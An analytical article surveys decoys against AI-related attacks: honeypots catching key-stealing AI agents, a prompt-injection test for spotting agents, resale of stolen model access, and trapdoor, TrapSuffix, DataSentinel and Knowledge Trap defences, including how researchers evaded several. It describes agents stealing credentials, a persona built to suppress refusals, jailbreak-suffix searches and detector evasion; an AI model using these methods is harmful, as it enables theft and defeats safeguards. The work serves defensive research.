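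The article's summary describes attempts to use the keys within ten seconds of each theft, which also goes beyond its evidence. The article gives details of Bedrock calls on only two dates, and those calls involved at most 18 keys. Its totals are slightly inconsistent too. It mentions six machines but lists seven locations, and it reports 25 refused calls, although the individual incidents add up to more than 50.

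The Brussels theft is the least certain. hrbrmstr writes that the machine obtained its key while posing as GrokBot, but also that it never appeared in the decoys' logs, whose last entry was twenty minutes earlier. The use of the key is well documented, but how the machine got it is unexplained.

### AI agents hunting for model keys

Stealing a key shows that an intruder wants access, but not what they want it for. Sekoia, a French security company, learned more about one intruder's aims from a decoy running Flowise, a program that connects models to databases, credentials and other tools. Sekoia reported in October 2026 that the intruder stole the decoy's credentials, then tried to turn its AI agent into a hacking assistant and gave it real reconnaissance material to analyse.

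Amazon collects such evidence on a much larger scale through MadPot, a decoy network that dates from the late 2010s. Amazon says the network provided intelligence on Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored group that allegedly planted spyware in American infrastructure. MadPot now has tens of thousands of sensors and records almost two billion interactions a day, according to Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026).

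The network recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, while attempts against other technologies rose by about 80%, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). The number of attackers may have grown much less.

CJ Moses reported on Amazon's security blog that between 3 October and 5 November 2026, MadPot decoys posing as services offering access to language models captured requests from attackers' AI agents. The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI to search for and exploit weaknesses, and their requests included notes on their own campaigns.

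In the largest campaign, agents looked for exposed AI applications, extracted API keys, checked that they worked and added them to a shared pool. The agents ran on models accessed with these keys, so the thefts helped to fund further thefts. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* adds that the operators gave the agents a list of countries to work through in order, told them to prefer companies' live sites to personal projects, and had them grade each credential by what it gave access to. The agents, or the people running them, had presumably mistaken the decoys for working model services and added them to the supply of stolen access.

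Written orders to steal keys are close to the best possible evidence of intent. The notes are weaker evidence of what the agents achieved, because an agent may record a success that never happened. They list hundreds of targets, but Amazon cautioned that the attackers had not necessarily breached all of them, and Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* reports that it could not verify every outcome. Amazon sensibly notified customers who might be affected so that they could check for themselves.

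Amazon also concluded, with moderate confidence, that several groups linked to China were responsible. It cited prompts in simplified Chinese, Chinese time-zone settings, the choice of tools and targets, and instructions not to attack mainland China. These clues are better than the slogans on GasPot's fuel tanks because they come from working notes that nobody seems to have written for an audience. However, some of them may reflect the software rather than the attackers. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* cites a report that the software's developer is a Chinese engineer, and the FBI says that various attackers use it.

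### Telling an agent from a script

Agents that hand over their notes are easy to identify, but most visitors send only commands. The defender then has to work out whether a person, a fixed script or a language model is choosing those commands. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, began testing for this in 2024.

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, started with a decoy for SSH, the standard way of logging in to a remote machine, and added instructions to the text it displayed, a technique called prompt injection. According to Palisade Research's *LLM Honeypot Explainer*, a model given a new instruction tends to follow it instead of the original. An ordinary script continues without following the added instructions. A person might follow them, but a model usually replies faster than a person can read and type, so the test also measures response time.

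Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* recorded more than eight million interactions in about three months, but only a handful of sessions appeared to come from an AI agent. One of those sessions averaged 1.6 seconds per response. The project's page later showed a total of 16,629,593 interactions.

The result suggests that AI agents were rare among SSH attackers at the time, but the test can miss them. A well-trained agent may recognise the planted instruction and ignore it, and so look like a script. A later web decoy used more clues. According to daily.dev's summary, the suspected agent found fake credentials in comments hidden in a page's code, worked in uneven bursts and changed its strategy partway through. A planted credential can therefore help identify the kind of visitor as well as record a theft, if finding it requires some understanding of the surrounding text.

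Amazon presented another case in December 2026. One MadPot sensor imitated an MCP server with tools for obtaining cloud credentials and running commands. A visitor asked for the list of tools and, 348 milliseconds after reading the descriptions, correctly used one to take the bait credentials. It tested them within ten seconds and soon afterwards opened a second connection by SSH.

Over 12.7 minutes, the visitor carried out 94 actions without a syntax error. It set up scheduled tasks to keep its access, listed storage and user accounts, and requested a key for Bedrock. It also tried five ways of removing the decoy's artificial data, switching after each failure. Computertrends reports that about a quarter of the actions came less than half a second apart, and that the longest pauses, 30 to 68 seconds, came when the visitor changed strategy.

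Amazon concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker was an autonomous agent. It argued that a person would have needed hours to understand the tools and would probably have made a typing error, and that a fixed script could not have used unfamiliar tools. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) notes that the tools had no public documentation.

The speed of the first theft is weak evidence that a language model carried it out. A reply in 348 milliseconds is quick even for a language model, and a script could have searched the list of tools for a word such as "credentials" and called whatever it found. The changes of method after each failure are much harder to script. The long pauses at those points also suggest that something was working out a new plan, though it might have been a person supervising the software.

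### How silver.inc sold access

Some thieves steal access to AI models for their own use, while others steal it to sell. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes an investigation in which Pillar Security linked activity on decoys in December 2025 and January 2026 to silver.inc, a commercial marketplace.

In Pillar's account, a scanner searches for exposed model and MCP servers, often using Shodan and Censys. Machines linked to silver.inc then send test requests to see which servers work. Finally, silver.inc sells unauthorised access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40 to 60%. It advertises on Discord and Telegram and accepts cryptocurrency and PayPal.

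The decoys recorded 35,000 sessions, an average of 972 a day. These figures reflect general activity against exposed AI systems more than silver.inc's business, because a separate campaign against MCP servers accounted for 60% of the traffic by the end of January.

Decoys can record the scan and the test but not the sale of access. To trace the sale, a defender could buy access from the reseller and check whether their own prompts arrive at a decoy, though this would mean paying a suspected criminal. Without such a purchase, the link between the servers tested and the access sold depends on the machines' connection to silver.inc.

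Pillar traced the operation to someone using the name "Hecker", which appears in a greeting on silver.inc's control panel. It also found that the site shared Cloudflare name servers and e-mail authentication records with nexeonai.com. The shared name servers are weak evidence of a link between the sites because Cloudflare assigns the same ones to many customers. The e-mail records may be stronger evidence of a link, but they don't show who ran the scanner.

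Resale also makes model use harder to trace. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* points out that when someone buys access through a reseller, the model's provider has no usable identity to pursue. If the access comes from a stolen key, the provider's logs identify the key's owner. A buyer could collect answers to train a surrogate model, and the owner would appear to be copying the provider's model. A planted AWS key records attempted unauthorised use but cannot reveal this copying, because AWS refuses the request before any model answers.

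### A stranger's coding session

Resale also brings people to a decoy they never went looking for. For example, Ullrich described a fake Ollama server that someone had apparently advertised as a leading model such as Anthropic's Opus.

Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026) states as fact that scanners found the server, gave it the names of sought-after models and added it to directories of free services. OffSeq also treats the repurposing as established. Both accounts rely on the same SANS Institute report, so they do not independently confirm what Ullrich presented as an inference. The requests for missing models fit his explanation well, although some scanners also request a fixed list of famous models from every server.

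The coding session is harder to explain as a scan. Besides the conversation and file listings, the request contained the names of the developer's working folders and a list of the tools the coding agent could use on the developer's machine. The decoy had not requested any of this.

The model's reply may include an instruction to read a file or run a command, and an agent set to approve such steps automatically will carry it out. Whoever controls the server can therefore control part of the developer's computer. The SANS decoy did not trigger any tools, but a criminal running the same server could have.

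A defender who treated every visitor as hostile would have recorded this developer as an attacker. The developer may have known the free service was dubious, or may have just copied its address from a forum.

The Codex session that Zenity Labs received probably looked like an ordinary developer's from the outside, but it contained a scanner for finding open LiteLLM servers and the scanner's results. Zenity Labs adds that the agent had a persona designed to suppress safety refusals. The operator could distinguish this visitor from an ordinary developer only by reading the session's contents, which an innocent developer would want to keep private.

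An operator could reject any request that includes a list of tools, or answer it with a plain warning that the server is not the advertised service. Either response would protect a misled customer, but Amazon would then not have received the ARTEX notes, which arrived in requests of this kind. As a compromise, software could check for known attack tools and delete everything else before an analyst sees it. The software will miss new tools, and a developer doing legitimate security work may still end up in the log.

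Planted keys raise fewer privacy problems, because an alert contains an address, a time and an attempted action, but nobody's files. Security Arsenal recommends leaving them in developers' code repositories. If a coding agent sends one to a rogue server and somebody tries it, the developer's employer learns that the session leaked. The alert still doesn't identify the thief, since the person who tried the key may have bought it.

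## HoneyModels and trapdoors: planted weaknesses that mark an attacker's inputs

A fake server or a planted key records nothing when an attacker sends inputs to the real model through an ordinary account. From 2019 to 2021, several research groups tried putting the decoy inside the model. They worked mostly with image classifiers, which assign each picture to a category. They deliberately trained a weakness into the model and expected anyone searching for weaknesses to find that one first.

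### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Changes too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake one traffic sign for another.

Attackers search for these changes by starting with an image and a wrong label they want the model to give it. The model's loss for that label is a number that falls as the model comes closer to choosing it. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate which change to each pixel would lower the loss, adjust the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeat until the model gives the wrong label. Most attacks work this way and differ mainly in how they keep the total change small.

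Customers have no reason to run such a search. If the defender can recognise an altered input that came from one, that input is good evidence that someone deliberately tried to fool the model, though that person may be a security researcher.

### How a trapdoor works

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All: Using Honeypots to Catch Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks*, called their planted weakness a trapdoor. They reasoned that an attacker's search for adversarial inputs, which moves towards lower loss, would reach a large artificial dip in the loss before a natural one.

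To embed a trapdoor, the defender chooses a label to protect and a trigger, such as a six-by-six-pixel square of random colours in one corner. The defender then blends the trigger faintly into copies of the training images. Each affected pixel keeps 90% of its own value and takes 10% from the trigger, so a pixel with brightness 200 under a trigger value of 50 becomes 185. The defender gives these copies the protected label and trains the model on both the copies and the normal images, so the model learns to give that label to anything containing the trigger. Attackers use the same technique to plant backdoors in other people's models.

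The defender next records the trapdoor's signature inside the network. A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. To compute the signature, the defender runs many images containing the trigger through the model and averages their activations just before the final output.

When a new image arrives, the model gives it a label, and the detector compares the image's activations *a* with that label's signature *s*. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are in the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common:

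cos(a, s) = (a · s) ÷ (|a| × |s|)

Suppose the layer had only three activations and the signature were (1, 4, 8), which has length 9. An altered image produces (2, 3, 6), with length 7. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 2 + 12 + 48 = 62, so the similarity is 62 ÷ (9 × 7), or 0.98. An ordinary photograph produces (8, 4, 1), also with length 9, and its similarity is 32 ÷ (9 × 9), or 0.40.

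The defender sets the alert threshold by scoring harmless images. If 50 out of 1,000 score above 0.80, a threshold of 0.80 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that threshold, the altered image raises an alert and the photograph doesn't. A harmless picture that produced (4, 4, 7) would score 0.94 and raise a false alarm. A threshold of 0.95 would prevent that false alarm, but would also miss altered images that resemble the signature less closely.

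### What the trapdoors caught

Shan and colleagues proved that an input will fool the model if the network's internal representation of it is similar enough to that of the trapdoor. They did not prove that an attacker's search will produce such an input, so the case for the method depends on experiments. They tested four classifiers, for handwritten digits, 43 kinds of traffic sign, ten kinds of object and the faces of 1,283 people, against six well-known attacks. With a trapdoor for every label, the detector caught at least 94% of the altered images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Accuracy on normal images fell by at most 1.04%.

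On a public service, harmless queries vastly outnumber hostile ones, so a false-alarm rate of 5% or even 2% would produce far more false alerts than true ones. The stricter 2% setting may also catch only 88% of the attacks. Counting alerts by account would help a great deal. At the 5% setting, a customer who sends 100 ordinary images should trigger about five alerts, while an attacker who sends 100 altered ones should trigger more than 90.

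The tests also assumed that the attacker has the model's parameters but not the detector. This assumption fits a service built on a published model, or one whose weights have been stolen. An attacker facing a closed model has to work from its answers, or build a surrogate model and search the surrogate instead.

### HoneyModels

*HoneyModels*, presented by Abdou, Sheatsley and colleagues at a military communications conference in 2021, uses a similar idea. A secret key determines the watermark, which is a pattern of which pixels to change and by how much. The defender adds the watermark to a share of the training images and gives each of them a random wrong label. The model learns to associate the watermark with a change of category, so an attacker looking for a small change that alters the label should tend to reproduce the watermark.

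During development, Abdou and colleagues used cosine similarity to measure how much of the watermark each attack reproduced. The finished detector reads the chosen pixels from the input, without looking inside the network, and uses logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to classify whether they resemble the watermark. They trained the classifier on 1,500 altered images, 500 from each of three attacks.

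They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs of objects. On MNIST, the detector correctly classified 69.5% of all images, altered and harmless, but caught only 54% of the altered ones. The abstract presents the 69.5% as the share of adversaries that HoneyModels reveal. The table compares HoneyModels with the average for trapdoors on the same two collections, although the two research teams used different sets of attacks.

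| Defence | Images | Altered images caught | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoors | MNIST | 98% | 5% |
| Trapdoors | CIFAR10 | 97% | 5% |
| HoneyModels | MNIST | 54.0% | 14.1% |
| HoneyModels | CIFAR10 | 50.5% | 37.8% |

The detector was 56.3% accurate on CIFAR10, not much better than chance. Its accuracy also depended heavily on the attack. On MNIST it was 97.5% accurate against an attack that spreads small changes over the whole image, but 45% accurate against one designed to change the image as little as possible.

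The loss in accuracy depended on how many training images carried the watermark. Marking as many as 90% of the MNIST images lowered the model's accuracy by 12%. For the detection tests, the researchers marked 30%, which lowered accuracy on MNIST much less. On CIFAR10, accuracy fell gradually as the share of marked images rose.

Abdou and colleagues argued that an attacker without the key would not know which pixels to leave alone. In support, they showed that altered images made on a HoneyModel were mostly hard to distinguish statistically from those made on a normal model. But they did not test an attack built to avoid the watermark, although such an attack had already defeated the trapdoors.

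### The break and the repair

After a conference had accepted the trapdoor paper, Nicholas Carlini of Google offered to test the defence. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, reports that the detector caught 0% of his altered images, even when it was allowed to flag 10% of harmless ones. The altered images were no more distorted than in the original tests. Given one altered image and one harmless image chosen at random, the detector rated the altered one more suspicious only 2% of the time, whereas a useful detector should usually do so.

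Carlini's attack took two and a half hours from the first look at the code, and it also succeeded without knowledge of the trapdoor's signature. Shan and colleagues had already tried an attack with the same basic formula, but it failed, and Carlini could not explain why. This is a good reason not to rely on defenders' tests of their own traps, even honest ones.

Shan and colleagues amended the defence before publication, and described in their paper how the original was broken and how they changed it. The new version compares only a small random sample of the activations, which the defender can keep changing, and plants several trapdoors for each label. On MNIST, sampling 5% of the activations reduced the success of Carlini's strongest attack from nearly 90% to about 40%. Extra trapdoors did little against that attack but helped against one that had to estimate the signature. Shan and colleagues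 called these results preliminary, and Carlini's paper includes no test of the amended version.

Bryniarski, Hingun, Carlini and colleagues soon broke the trapdoor defence in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021). They attacked a version with random sampling on CIFAR10, and practically every attempt succeeded at a false-alarm rate of 5%. More than 90% still succeeded when the detector rejected half of all harmless images, and the defence's creators confirmed that the images evaded detection. The version they describe seems to have kept one random sample, so a defender who changes the sample constantly might do somewhat better. He, Zhu and colleagues separately got past several configurations of the defence in *Feature-Indistinguishable Attack to Circumvent Trapdoor-Enabled Defense*.

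Trapdoors for text had a similar history. Some attacks find a short phrase that changes a classifier's output on almost any text. Adding "zoning zoombie" to "this movie is awesome", for example, turned a positive rating negative. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, trained classifiers to respond strongly to planted phrases such as "queen gambit", so that an attacker's search would find those phrases or similar ones. Their detector caught up to 99% of attacks, with under 2% false alarms in most tests. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) described an attack that evaded it.

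These results undermine the trap's main attraction, because a planted weakness catches only attackers who don't know about it or don't adapt to it. A fake server has the same limitation, but its failure is less serious because an attacker who recognises the decoy still has to find the real server, whereas one who avoids a trapdoor has already fooled the real model.

### Planted weaknesses in language models

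Trapdoors for image classifiers are now mostly of historical interest. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still lists them but repeats the results from 2020. The closest recent successor protects language models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model give an answer it should refuse.

One kind of jailbreak adds a suffix, often a meaningless string of tokens, to a harmful question. The attacker finds the suffix with a search much like the one used to produce adversarial images. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) chose 100 rare tokens and trained models so that suffixes containing them score well in the search but usually produce a harmless answer. Some attack programs stop as soon as the model no longer refuses, so they can count a harmless answer as a success. With one such program, every apparent success against two of the three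 models was false, as were 96% against the third. If a suffix does work, the defender hopes to find a trap token in it.

The abstract gives an average attack success rate below 0.01%, which appears to be a slip, since the detailed results give 0.01 as a fraction, or 1%. That figure includes only successful attacks that left no trace. In total, 124 of 1,500 attempts (five attacks, three models and 100 questions) produced a harmful answer. That is about 8%, still well below the 53% on the undefended models.

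The tracing results are less convincing. Trap tokens appeared in 109 of the 124 successful suffixes (87.9%), but 91 of those 109 came from a single attack whose successful suffixes all contained them. For the other four attacks, only 18 of 33 successful suffixes contained trap tokens.

A single trap token is enough to mark a prompt as traceable. Du and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at the 80th percentile of ordinary prompts, which guarantees only that at most one in five of them would exceed it. The true share may be far lower because the tokens are rare, and a service with millions of users would need it to be. A match suggests that somebody optimised the suffix against a model with this trap, but it doesn't identify the attacker, since the same tokens attract every attacker.

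Du and colleagues tested an attacker who knew every trap token and avoided them all. The resulting suffixes carried no mark, but none worked, even after a much longer search. This is encouraging because the same attack succeeded on 28% of questions without the defence. However, the test covered only 25 questions, one model and one of the weaker attacks. Two stronger attacks succeeded about 90% of the time on that model without the defence, and nobody has reported how they perform when they avoid the trap tokens. Carlini's result suggests waiting for an outsider to try to break the defence before trusting it.

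The three models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, are small and no longer current. The researchers also tested whether some of the suffixes worked on commercial models, including GPT-4.1-Mini, but they could not install the trap in those models. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of this kind of planted weakness in a frontier model. The method also doesn't cover jailbreaks written in ordinary language, which involve no search for a suffix.

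A defender can avoid weakening the main model by putting the weakness in a separate one. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to detect prompt injection in web pages and documents that a model will read. The detector asks a second model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the key is missing from the reply, the second model has probably obeyed an instruction hidden in the text. Liu and colleagues trained that model to be unusually easy to mislead, so that hidden instructions would make it omit the key. False alarms were close to zero, and the detector missed at most 7% of existing attacks.

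Other researchers soon found problems with this design too. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) identified a structural flaw in the secret-key test that further training cannot easily fix. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined DataSentinel and other defences, and reports that attacks adapted to each defence got past every detector it evaluated. The paper still describes detectors as useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers, and the same can fairly be said of trapdoors.

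Some recent systems described as honeypots plant no weakness. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) has a second model offer suspicious-looking but harmless options during a conversation and checks whether the user pursues them. *HoneyTrap* (2026) uses several cooperating models to mislead a user who works towards a jailbreak over many turns. Repeatedly following the bait is better evidence of intent than a strange string of tokens, although the bait may also tempt people who are only curious.

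### Why ordinary copying goes unnoticed

All these traps detect inputs designed to make a model misbehave, but extraction doesn't require such inputs. To copy a traffic-sign classifier, an attacker can send it 10,000 normal photographs of signs and train a surrogate on the labels it returns. The attacker wants correct labels, so they have no reason to search for a weakness or trigger the trapdoor. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector would flag about 500 of the photographs, as it would for an honest customer who sent the same number.

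Shan and colleagues queried a protected traffic-sign model with artificially generated images, trained a substitute on its answers, and used the substitute to make adversarial images. The substitute had picked up the original's trapdoor, and the detector caught more than 95% of the adversarial images when the researchers sent them to the original. But the alerts came after the copying was complete, and only because the copier returned to attack the original. Someone who wants to sell the substitute, or use it to avoid paying for the original, never sends an adversarial image, so the detector never raises an alert. To catch the copying itself, the defender needs bait that attracts people who want correct answers, such as the planted topics in *Let Them Steal* (2026).

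## Knowledge Trap and the detection of extraction queries

In *Let Them Steal* (June 2026), Yuyang Dai and Yushun Dong of Florida State University describe Knowledge Trap, a defence they designed to bait people who copy models with true facts that are almost useless for the copy's intended task. It exploits the fact that some extraction programs choose their next question based on the last answer.

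### How a copier chooses questions

An attacker's query budget is the number of questions they can send to the model they want to copy. Price, rate limits and the risk of a ban restrict it. RAND's *Model Extraction* warns that without rate limits, an attacker can collect thousands of question-and-answer pairs and train a copy for a fraction of the original cost.

A copier with a small budget does better by asking about things the surrogate doesn't yet know. One way to find them is to measure perplexity, which is high when a text surprises a model:

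perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the surrogate gave to the text's n tokens. The perplexity is 2 if it gave every token a probability of 1/2, and 50 if it gave every token 1/50.

The main attack Dai and Dong defend against combines this measure with a search through names. The program extracts diseases, drugs and other named entities from each answer, turns them into candidate questions, and sends the one with the highest surprise score under the surrogate model. For example, an answer about high blood pressure might mention beta blockers, and a question about beta blockers might then lead to asthma.

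In the paper's medical test, the choice of queries strongly affected how often the copy and the original gave the same answer to exam questions. With 500 queries and no defence, the two agreed on 47.2% of exam questions when the queries were random, 55.1% when they were the most uncertain questions from a fixed list, and 62.3% when they followed up on names.

The training method also affects how many queries an attacker needs to copy a model. *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (2024) found that copies improve with more queries until they reach a plateau. On one set of questions, its method reached the plateau with about 87% fewer queries than ordinary training.

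Follow-up questions may matter less than Dai and Dong's figures suggest. In *MapSteal* (2026), a newer attack that expands outward from a set of starting questions, a medical surrogate trained on a 500-query budget was only 1.59 percentage points more accurate than one trained on 40 starting questions. In cybersecurity, the follow-ups added 0.88 points. If most of the benefit comes from the starting questions, a defence that makes the attacker waste follow-ups can remove little of it.

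### PRADA and HODA

Earlier defenses tried to detect model copying from the queries themselves, mostly queries to image classifiers. PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, was the first such detector for deep neural networks. It measures how far each new image is from earlier ones that received the same label. These distances roughly follow a bell curve for an ordinary customer, but not for an attacker who makes new images by slightly altering old ones.

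*HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2022) detects model extraction using how hard each image is for the model to classify. During training, a classifier's label for an image may change several times before it settles, and the labels of easy images settle early. The defender saves versions of the classifier during training and later runs each customer's images through all of them. Suppose five saved versions label an image cat, dog, dog, dog and dog. The label settled at the second version, so the image's hardness score is 1 on a scale from 0 to 4.

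HODA compares the spread of a customer's scores with the spread for normal images. Attackers who lack suitable images generate them or borrow them from another collection, and hardly any of these are easy for the classifier. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues report a high detection rate after 100 of the 50,000 images they allow an attacker to send. One attack with borrowed images on a classifier with 94.4% accuracy produced a copy with 79.9%, or 66.9% if the classifier returned only labels.

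HODA is less promising for language models because it assumes that the copier has few inputs like the model's training data, and anyone can write a realistic medical question or download an old exam. Running every prompt through several saved versions of a large language model would also take a lot of computation. In Dai and Dong's medical test, PRADA lowered agreement only from 62.3% to 61.8%.

### A graph of true but unhelpful facts

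Dai and Dong's Knowledge Trap assumes that the operator never blocks, slows or refuses anyone, even a copier, and can only add a hint to an answer or serve a prepared one. The prepared answers come from a collection of honey-inputs that covers 1,500 topics each in medicine, finance and law. The topics are obsolete ideas, such as the theory that an imbalance of bodily fluids causes disease, along with marginal classification systems and procedures that few people need.

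A Gemini model proposed 4,230 medical topics, and Dai and Dong removed those that shared too much vocabulary with the exams. For each remaining topic, they trained a small model on 50 questions and answers and kept the topic only if the model's exam score rose by no more than two percentage points. Generating the medical topics cost $4.52 in fees. The paper reports that the largest gain from any retained topic was zero, but at least 318 of the 1,500 retained topics fail a stricter limit of half a point, so some may be slightly useful.

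Each prepared answer names three other topics in the collection and none outside it, so the topics form a graph, or network, with no links leading out.

Suppose a copier asks how beta blockers lower blood pressure. The model answers correctly, but if the defence has flagged the copier as suspicious, it adds a sentence saying that the mechanism resembles an idea from humoral pathology. Dai and Dong call this added sentence a breadcrumb. The copier's program extracts the unfamiliar name, finds that the surrogate model predicts it poorly, and asks about it next. The prepared answer names three other obscure ideas, and the program then asks about those. In a 200-query test, 90.5% of the queries after the first breadcrumb were about ideas in the defence's graph of linked ideas.

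Dai and Dong also offer a proof that the graph must absorb a minimum share of the copier's remaining queries. If k planted topics join a queue of F genuine ones, they put the chance that the next query goes to a planted topic at p = k ÷ (F + k) or more. For m remaining queries, they give the minimum share as

1 − (1 − p)^m

With three planted topics, ten genuine ones and 20 queries, p is 3/13, or 23%, and the formula gives 99.5%. This cannot be a true minimum, because the measured value is lower, at 90.5%. The formula gives the chance that at least one of the 20 queries enters the graph. The argument supports only a much weaker guarantee, that the average share is at least 23%.

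### The suspicion score

The defence decides when to add hints by scoring each query on its length, its wording and its position in the session:

score = α + γ × L + φ × K + min(η, ρ × n ÷ B)

L is 1 if the query has at least eight tokens and 0 otherwise. K responds to words such as "define", "explain" and "which". The query's position is n, and B is the copier's total budget, which a real operator would have to guess. With the published settings and a budget of 500, this becomes

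score = 0.20 + 0.15 × L + 0.15 × K + min(0.35, 0.7 × n ÷ 500)

Hints begin when the score passes 0.60. If K is at most 1, a long query with a keyword scores 0.50 before its position in the session is added. Such a query would score 0.507 if it were the fifth in the session, and would not pass the threshold until the 72nd, where it would score 0.6008. But the paper reports that hints began at step 5.

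The paper never defines K exactly. It comes closest in an appendix on false alarms, where the keyword term adds at most 0.15 when a query contains one of the listed words. That caps K at 1 and the whole score at 0.85, yet the attacker's average score in the same appendix is 0.86.

K might instead count keywords. A long query with two keywords would then score 0.65 immediately, which could explain an early start. But an innocent request to "explain which of these drugs is safest during pregnancy" would also score 0.65 immediately, and the appendix's reassurance about ordinary users would be wrong.

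The results for other thresholds don't fit the formula either. The table assumes that K is at most 1. Without any defence, agreement was 62.3%.

| Threshold | Earliest query the formula allows | Reported start | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 59.8% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 56.4% |
| 0.6 | 72 | 5 | 54.1% |
| 0.7 | 143 | 115 | 63.7% |
| 0.8 | 215 | 58 | 65.8% |

Any query that scores above 0.8 also scores above 0.7, so a threshold of 0.8 should never trigger before one of 0.7. Dai and Dong attribute the earlier trigger at 0.8 to occasional keywords, but keywords cannot explain this if both tests used the same queries. The experiments probably used a different score from the one the paper describes.

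The discrepancy matters because the defence seems to work only if it starts early. When hints began at step 58 or 115, the copy agreed with the original slightly more often than a copy made without the defence did. An operator who implemented the printed formula would start hints at query 72 or later and might get no protection.

### What the trap cost the copier

The main experiments used GPT-4.1 as the original and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, as the surrogate. With 500 queries, Knowledge Trap lowered average agreement across five benchmarks from 44.0% to 37.8%. The next best defence, HoneypotNet, which plants a mark in copies, lowered it to 42.4%. Knowledge Trap's effect was largest in medicine, where agreement on one exam fell from 62.3% to 54.1%, and smallest on a set of financial questions, where it fell from 28.4% to 25.7%.

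Agreement includes cases where both models give the same wrong answer, so Dai and Dong also measured the copy's accuracy. On the medical exam, it fell from 58.3% to 50.1%, while GPT-4.1 scored 78.0%.

It is hard to say what share of the stolen ability this represents, because Dai and Dong define the copier's gain as the improvement over the untrained surrogate but don't report how well that surrogate did. Llama already knows some medicine, so part of the 62.3% must come from that. In a related medical test, the trap absorbed 75.5% of the copier's queries, but agreement fell by only 7.8 points. Either the copy learned most of what it did from the remaining quarter of the queries, or much of its score came from what Llama already knew.

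When Dai and Dong tested the parts separately, the graph without the detector lowered agreement by 3.9 points and the detector without hints lowered it by 3.2. The full system lowered it by 8.2. They conclude that the parts reinforce each other, since 8.2 is more than the sum of 7.1, although each of these figures varied by about a point between runs. They don't explain how a detector that neither blocks anyone nor adds hints could lower agreement.

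The trap still worked against copiers with larger query budgets. With 1,000 queries, agreement was 57.2% with the trap and 68.5% without it. The gap of 11.3 points shrank to 8.1 at 2,000 queries, by which time the copier had used up part of the graph. A copier did worse with 1,000 queries against the trap than with 500 queries without it. If the result holds up, the trap at least doubles the number of queries needed to make a copy this way.

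### Copiers who ignore the hints

A hint works only if the attacker's program uses it to choose later queries. Dai and Dong tested five ways of choosing queries on the medical exam, each limited to 500 queries.

| How the copier chooses queries | Sessions flagged | Queries spent in the graph | Fall in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows names in the last answer | 91.2% | 75.5% | 7.8 points |
| Picks uncertain questions from a fixed list | 81.2% | 29.8% | 4.4 points |
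| Writes questions where the surrogate is weakest | 83.5% | 15.5% | 2.6 points |
| Uses a list prepared in advance | 51.0% | 20.0% | 2.7 points |
| Imitates ordinary exam questions | 15.0% | 7.7% | 0.9 points |

The last result varied by 1.1 points between runs, so it may not reflect a real effect. The figure for fixed lists is also uncertain, because a second test of an attack that picks uncertain questions from a list found a fall of 8.3 points. That is almost double the fall in the table and as large as the fall for the attack the trap was built to catch.

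A copier who knows about the trap can try to avoid it. Removing sentences that resembled known hints barely helped, because the hints come in 20 wordings and the filter mostly removed genuine text. Discarding answers that seemed irrelevant backfired, because the copier threw away good answers along with bad ones. But the hint always comes at the end of an answer, so a copier could ignore the last sentence when looking for names. Dai and Dong do not report testing this.

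Splitting the queries among sessions was a more effective way to evade the trap, because the score resets each session. The copier in this test also wrote short questions and avoided the keywords. The trap still lowered agreement by 5.6 points in a single session of 500 queries, but the reduction fell to 2.5 points over ten sessions and to 1.1 points, with a variation of 1.4, over 20 sessions of 25 queries.

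According to the printed formula, the defence should have failed completely here. Short queries without keywords can never score above 0.55, and even long ones with keywords cannot reach 0.60 in a session of 50. Dai and Dong suggest adding up suspicion across all of an account's sessions. That would help against a copier with one account, but a copier with thousands of accounts could split the work among them.

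### Zero false alarms in 8,242 questions

Dai and Dong passed 8,242 questions from the five benchmarks through the detector, and it flagged none. The false-positive rate on such questions could still be as high as about 0.036%, the 95% upper limit, which is the value of p at which (1 − p)^8242 equals 5%. At that rate, a service with a million harmless queries a day would have about 360 false alarms a day. If it also received 100 hostile queries a day, most alerts could be false even if the detector caught them all.

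That calculation wrongly treats the questions as a random sample of real traffic. Real customers paste in documents, ask follow-up questions and run programs that send the same kind of request all day. The test also had almost no chance of finding a false alarm, because it apparently scored each question on its own, and a question at the start of a session cannot score much above 0.50 on the printed formula.

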